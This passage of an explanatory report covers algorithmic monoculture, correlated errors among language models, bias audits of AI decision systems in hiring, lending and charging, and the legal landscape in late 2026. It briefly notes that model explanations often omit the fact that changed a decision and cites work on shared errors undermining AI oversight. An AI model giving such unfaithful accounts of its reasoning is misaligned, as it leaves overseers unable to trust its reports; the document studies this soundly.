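But independent recruiters would also agree about some applicants, because some are less suitable. Suppose 40% of applicants are strong and 60% are weak, and each of ten recruiters independently rejects 30% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones. Each recruiter still rejects 60% overall, but all ten now reject about 6% of applicants, which is about ten times the 0.6% in the first calculation, even though the recruiters share no model.

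Bommasani and colleagues checked their baseline using a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent invented applications to large US companies. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers made the applications about equally appealing, which left few weak applicants for employers to agree on rejecting. Some of the employers also used algorithms, so the experiment doesn't isolate human decisions.

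The researchers also ran 939 of the real applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the simulation limited applicants to positions linked by shared applicants to the one they had actually sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

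### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Monoculture can also harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers who all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm can end up hiring weaker candidates overall.

In an invented example, two employers each have one job, and the same three people apply to both. One applicant is outstanding and worth 100 to an employer, one is ordinary and worth 10, and one is unsuitable and worth nothing. The employers hire in random order. Each has a manager who usually ranks the applicants correctly, but 20% of the time ranks the ordinary applicant first, the unsuitable one second, and the outstanding one last. The outstanding applicant goes without a job only if both managers make this mistake, which happens 4% of the time if their errors are independent.

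An algorithm makes the same mistake only 10% of the time. But if both employers use it, they always make the mistake together, so the outstanding applicant now goes without a job 10% of the time.

| How the employers choose | Average value of each employer's hire |
|---|---|
| Both rely on their managers | 53 each |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 58.5 with the algorithm, 49.5 with the manager |
| Both use the algorithm | 50 each |

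Each employer gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They both end up worse off than when they relied on their managers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen when two conditions hold. First, an independent look at the remaining applicants must be better on average than taking the second name on the first employer's list. Second, an employer must benefit when its competitor chooses less accurately. Only some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. The problem also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, which in the example means erring less than 4% of the time.

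The loss in the total quality of hires may be small. It was about 4% in one example with two employers and about 0.2% in one with three. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. These results don't show what happens to gaps between groups.

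### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Employers may not avoid monoculture by using language models from different companies, because those models can still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

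The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 75% if all the employers had shared one model and 0.3% if each had picked applicants independently at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable.

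Measurements of shared error have a similar problem, because models may fail together on questions that are simply hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared after accounting for each question's difficulty. But if every model in a study has the same blind spot, this adjustment will treat the affected questions as hard and hide the shared error. In a larger and more varied set of models, the paper found similarities among models from the same developer or family, which it presents as evidence of some real monoculture.

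*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that question difficulty explains little of this trend. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models and found real similarity, but also some variety when the prompts differed.

Using different models helps a wrongly rejected person only if some of them judge that person correctly. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that structural biases can lead equally good models to rate the same qualified people as risky. This could happen in lending if every lender's model relied on the same thin credit files.

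### The case for uniform decisions

Having many human decision-makers protects people less than the 0.6% figure suggests, because humans share biases too. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with non-native accents. Most of the New York bail judges had a conditional gap that disadvantaged Black defendants, so a different judge would often have had the same bias.

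Variety among decision-makers also makes outcomes depend on luck. Some New York judges released noticeably more defendants than others, although the courts gave them similar cases. A single rule would remove that difference. How much this matters depends on the decision, because a rejected job applicant can try another employer but a defendant can't take the same bail hearing to another judge. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that arbitrariness in hiring is not, by itself, a legal or moral problem.

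A shared ranking doesn't necessarily leave more people without work, either. Suppose ten employers with one job each rank the same 25 applicants identically. The first employer hires the top applicant, the second hires the next, and so on until ten people have jobs. Fifteen people don't get a job, the same number as if the employers had ranked them differently. The 60% figure therefore fits decisions with a fixed pass mark, such as many loan approvals and automated first screenings, better than it fits final hiring.

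A single shared algorithm may leave out as many people as a mix of algorithms would, but they may be different people. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, sharing one algorithm could exclude that entire group, while a mix would probably leave its members some openings. Hedden and Raghavan show that under other assumptions, the risk of excluding a whole group is the same either way, or greater with a mix.

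A shared model can also reduce the advantage of people who have the time and money to apply to many employers. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers filled a fixed number of jobs. When employers ranked applicants at random, people who applied to 30 employers were about seven times as likely to get a job as people who applied to one. When every employer used the same language model, people who applied to 30 were only about twice as likely.

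One model is also easier to examine and correct than thousands of people, because researchers can rerun it on past applicants, as Bommasani and colleagues did. An update to a shared model reaches every employer that uses it, whether it corrects a fault or introduces one. A successful lawsuit against a vendor could have a similar reach. Virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, and Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

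Monoculture can also make the selective labels problem worse by hiding the evidence needed to correct a model. When employers disagree, one may hire someone whom another wrongly rejected, and that person's work reveals the error. If they all follow the same model, nobody hires that person and the evidence never appears. Hedden and Raghavan consider this lack of exploration perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. Those who shared all their information failed to identify the better option more often than those split into separate groups, because a few early bad results could put everyone off it.

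An exploration bonus, like the one in the simulated résumé screener, could reduce this problem. But an employer that interviews an unfamiliar applicant pays the full cost of the interview, while every other user of the model also benefits from what the model learns. Employers may therefore prefer a model that doesn't explore.

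## How should more capable AI decision-makers be checked for bias?

An applicant who suspects a recruiter of discrimination has to show why the recruiter turned them down. The recruiter may lie about the reason, or may not know it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the choice, because investigators can change one fact in an application and run it again, and can look up what the designers built the algorithm to predict.

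Their example is a property company accused of favouring men in hiring. The company replies that it values work experience, which its male applicants have more of, and nobody can tell whether this is an excuse. If an algorithm had chosen the staff, experts could run it on men and women who were otherwise alike. Suppose it treats them the same but was trained to predict first-year sales, a target that puts women at a disadvantage. The experts could retrain it to predict sales over two years. If the disadvantage disappears and total sales barely change, the company will struggle to defend its original target.

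An algorithm trained to copy people's decisions can also expose their bias. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a British medical school that trained a program in the 1980s to reproduce its staff's admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the staff had done so.

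To check an algorithm for bias, investigators need the algorithm itself, its training data and a record of the designers' choices. They don't need to read its code, which generally can't show what the algorithm will do. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make companies keep all three, and warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

### How far this works for language models

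An employer that uses a language model over the internet can rerun applications through it, but usually can't inspect how the developer trained it. The model has no single training target to examine, so investigators would have to look at the employer's prompt instead.

A language model can give different answers to the same application, so investigators also have to run each application many times. If the model accepts a man's application in nine runs out of ten and a woman's otherwise identical application in seven, chance could easily explain the difference, but it could not if the figures were 900 and 700 out of 1,000.

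A developer may withdraw a model version before a rejected applicant gets to court, and then nobody can rerun the decision. The employer therefore has to save the application, the prompt and the model's answer, and record the model version, its settings and what staff did next. If the model's weights are public, the employer can also keep a copy of the model. The model's explanation can't replace these records, because models often leave out the fact that changed their decision.

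Investigators also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Age is one of the main grounds of *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over hiring software. But Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data exchanged for the case did not include it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

### A comparative audit, step by step

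Altered applications can show that a model reacts to race, but only a comparative audit can show whether it is more biased than the people it would replace. In this invented example, a bank is considering using a language model to decide the small loans that its loan officers now handle.

The bank starts by recording how the officers decide without the model. For each application, it saves the file, the decision and, if it made a loan, whether the borrower repaid. It asks applicants for their race and sex on a separate form that neither the officers nor the model will see. The bank has to collect these records before the officers see the model's advice, because decisions made after that can't serve as a human baseline.

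Next, the bank runs the model on the same applications, but nobody sees its answers or acts on them. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and model both approve | 650 | 540 |
| Only the officer approves | 50 | 60 |
| Only the model approves | 70 | 110 |
| Both refuse | 230 | 290 |

The officers approve 70% of group A and 60% of group B, a raw gap of 10 points. The model would approve 72% and 65%, a gap of 7 points. A silent run puts no applicant at risk, so it is a good time to reject a bad model. But the 180 people whom only the model would approve never got a loan, so the bank can't tell whether they would have repaid.

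To find out, the bank has to let the model decide some real cases. It can randomly assign each new application to an officer or the model. If that is impractical, it can switch its branches to the model in a random order. Letting branches volunteer would be easier, but the volunteers might differ from the rest.

The bank still won't know whether applicants refused by both the officer and the model would have repaid. For small loans, it could approve a random sample of all applicants, regardless of the officer's or model's decision, and see how many repay. A court can't release people at random, so it would have to extrapolate across strict and lenient judges, as researchers did in New York. Suppose the bank estimates from its sample that 80% of group A and 75% of group B would repay, and that approval rates in the trial match those in the silent run.

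| | Officers, A and B | Model, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among people who would repay | 80% and 70% | 85% and 80% |
| Approved, among people who would default | 30% and 30% | 20% and 20% |
| Raw gap | 10 points | 7 points |
| Conditional gap | 8 points | 4 points |

The model halves the conditional gap and makes fewer bad loans. But if the officers and the model each decide 1,000 applications from each group, the margin of error on the change in the raw gap is about 6 points, twice the size of the improvement. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the officers and the model would each have to decide more than 8,000 applications from each group. The silent run has a smaller margin, about 3 points, because the officers and the model judge the same people. A small employer may never have enough cases of its own, and combining cases from different jobs can hide gaps within each job.

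If officers can override the model, the bank should record each override, its direction and the reason for it, then compare overrides across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this is possible only because the model's recommendation is on file to compare with the officer's decision.

The bank should rerun a stored set of applications whenever the developer updates the model or someone changes the prompt. Checking the overall approval rate is not enough. Suppose a new version approves 20 more people in group A and 20 fewer in group B. Total approvals stay the same, but the raw gap grows by 4 points.

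The bank should also keep sending a small random share of applications to officers. If the model decides everything, the bank's data on human decisions will soon be out of date, and it will only be able to compare each new model with the last one. Keeping this human comparison matters more as models take over more of the work.

### Testing California's race-blind charging

A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make an initial decision about whether to charge someone based on a police report with race, names and skin colour removed. The state encouraged them to use AI for the redaction and told them to check that it worked, but said little about how.

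Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a tool they had built that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find and remove the details. In early 2025, 29 of California's 58 counties reported using bc2. The task is difficult because the tool has to remove "Will" when it is a name but not when it is a verb, and "black" when it describes a person but not when it describes a car.

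The researchers used public records requests to collect 4,879 police reports from 42 states. Their main test used 1,067 reports with long, uncensored narratives. A report counted as a failure if it had even one missed detail. A more capable model, GPT-5.5, searched for missed details. Because the two models might miss the same details, people also checked a random sample, and the researchers used those checks to correct the estimates.

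The first version of bc2 missed at least one detail it should have hidden in 30% of reports. For example, it did not always recognise "W/F" as an abbreviation for a white woman. After the researchers rewrote its instructions, the figure fell to 6.7%, and only 3.3% of reports still contained a detail that the law requires prosecutors to hide. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers tested the new instructions on the same reports where they had found the errors.

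Prosecutors' offices had flagged incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of cases. The test used different reports from theirs, but an office that waits for staff to notice errors probably misses many of them.

The researchers also tested whether the law would hide race if software followed it perfectly. A language model rated possible clues to race in 1,445 reports, and a statistical model used those ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white. The table gives the AUC for people arrested in the same county, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

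| What the reader can see | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| The report without the details that the law covers | 0.702 |
| The report also without locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the county and alleged offence | 0.529 |

Following the law leaves an AUC 0.173 above the level for basic facts alone. Removing the extra details, as bc2 does, cuts that gap by 0.075, or 43%. A test of whether bc2 followed the law would have missed the problem, because the law leaves out important clues.

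The study doesn't show whether race-blind charging made prosecutors' decisions more equal. Earlier research on racial bias in charging has mixed results, so some places may have had little bias to remove. Walia and colleagues also suggest that prosecutors who can't see a suspect's race may assume that everyone belongs to the group they see most often. A randomised trial is the right way to measure the effect on charging decisions, and the researchers have completed one. The published validation is a good example of how to test such a tool, but it came late, since prosecutors had already used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

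### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An institution that finds a gap in error rates between groups may be able to reduce it by choosing a different model, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose two groups each contain 500 people who would repay a loan. One model wrongly refuses 60 of them in group A and 140 in group B, while another wrongly refuses 100 in each. If the models are otherwise alike, they make the same number of errors, but the gap in wrongful refusal rates is 16 percentage points with the first model and zero with the second.

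*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. A developer can train many models with different inputs, settings or targets, discard the less accurate ones, and compare the gaps between groups in those that remain.

In a US disparate impact case over hiring, an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose. The applicant then has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Few rejected applicants could train another model to prove that. Black and colleagues propose that companies should instead have to show that they made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using their own.

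One objection is that choosing a model for its effects on racial groups is itself a decision based on race. The US Justice Department makes this argument about disparate impact rules in general, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, Courthouse News Service, 2026). A supporter of searching could reply that the chosen model need not use race and applies the same rule to everyone. But the developer does use race to choose the model, and in the example, 40 more good borrowers in group A are refused a loan. It is unclear how courts would view this.

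Searching can also make a model look fairer than it is. If a developer trains 200 models and picks the one with the smallest gap, part of that result is luck, and the gap will probably be larger among new applicants. The developer should therefore test the chosen model on data not used to train or select it. A search can't fix a biased target or supply information missing from thin credit files. But if the model still has a smaller gap on new data and is just as accurate, a company has little reason to prefer one with a larger gap.

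### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes AI used for recruitment, credit scoring and some court work as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and ensure that a person can oversee and override the system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The technical standards companies need were not ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties are unchanged. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only gained time.

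European law already bans indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, even when nobody intended it. An organisation can defend a practice by giving an objective and reasonable justification. But as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, an applicant refused a loan by a bank's website can't see how it treated other applicants, so they will struggle to show that the bank has a case to answer.

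US federal agencies are moving away from disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department called the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) employment guidelines unconstitutional. The department would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of disparate impact in August, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026).

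Evidence may also become scarcer. The EEOC has voted to publish a proposal to end employers' duty to report their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

Workers can still sue over disparate impact despite the Justice Department's opinion, because Congress wrote it into the main federal statute on job discrimination in 1991. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test case for AI hiring software. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies discriminating, and the court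 has not decided whether it did.

More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and not to let other applicants sue as a class. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is a weak substitute for a human baseline because it relies on the accounts of people who joined the lawsuit. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for all applicants, by age, at both sets of employers.

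In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act, which had never taken effect. The new law, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, even if a person makes the final choice (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Someone who gets an unfavourable decision must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a meaningful human review. Institutions must keep records, but individuals can't sue under the law, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*).

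It is less clear how soon Colorado will enforce the law. The state attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier act. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline.

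California's new privacy rules start on the same day. They apply when a large enough business lets software make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the software's output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person, with an exception for some hiring and admissions tools.

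None of these duties requires an institution to measure how its staff made decisions before it adopted the system. The EU and Colorado rules provide for human oversight or review without requiring evidence that the people involved are less biased than the system. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software, but these compare groups with each other and don't compare the software with recruiters. Disparate impact law comes closest, because a worker could point to the employer's previous way of hiring as the less discriminatory alternative. That argument would still require records of how the previous method had worked.

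### Should a fairer system decide alone?

Suppose the bank's audit is large enough to show that its model has a smaller conditional gap than its officers. If the officers' overrides would widen that gap again, allowing overrides means refusing reliable borrowers in group B just to keep humans involved. The officers may also add little real review. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without reading the files would fail California's test. The case for routine review is much stronger when reviewers have important information that the model lacks, as the child-protection screeners did.

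An audit measures averages, and a model that is fairer on average can still be badly wrong about one person. An applicant whose credit file includes a stranger's debt needs to reach somebody who can correct it. Such errors are a good reason to allow appeals, but not to have an officer approve every loan.

Accountability is another common reason to keep a person in charge. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues in its court filings that it only supplies software and that employers choose whom to reject. An employer might blame the software. But the law can hold an institution responsible without requiring a person to approve each decision. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Connecticut has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

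Legitimacy is harder to deal with. A defendant facing jail may reasonably want to be heard by a judge who has to give reasons and can be removed from office, even if a model would be fairer on average. Another defendant might object just as reasonably to being jailed because a strict judge was on duty that day. An audit can't settle this disagreement, though it matters less when the decision is about a small loan.

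A bank that lets the model decide and has officers hear appeals would have to audit the appeals too. In the bank example, the model refuses 28% of group A and 35% of group B. Suppose 30% of those refused in group A appeal, compared with 10% in group B, and officers accept half of the appeals from each group. The raw gap in refusal rates then rises from 7 points to about 9.5, nearly as large as when officers decided everything. The bank could avoid some of this increase by automatically sending all borderline refusals to an officer, whether or not the applicant appeals.
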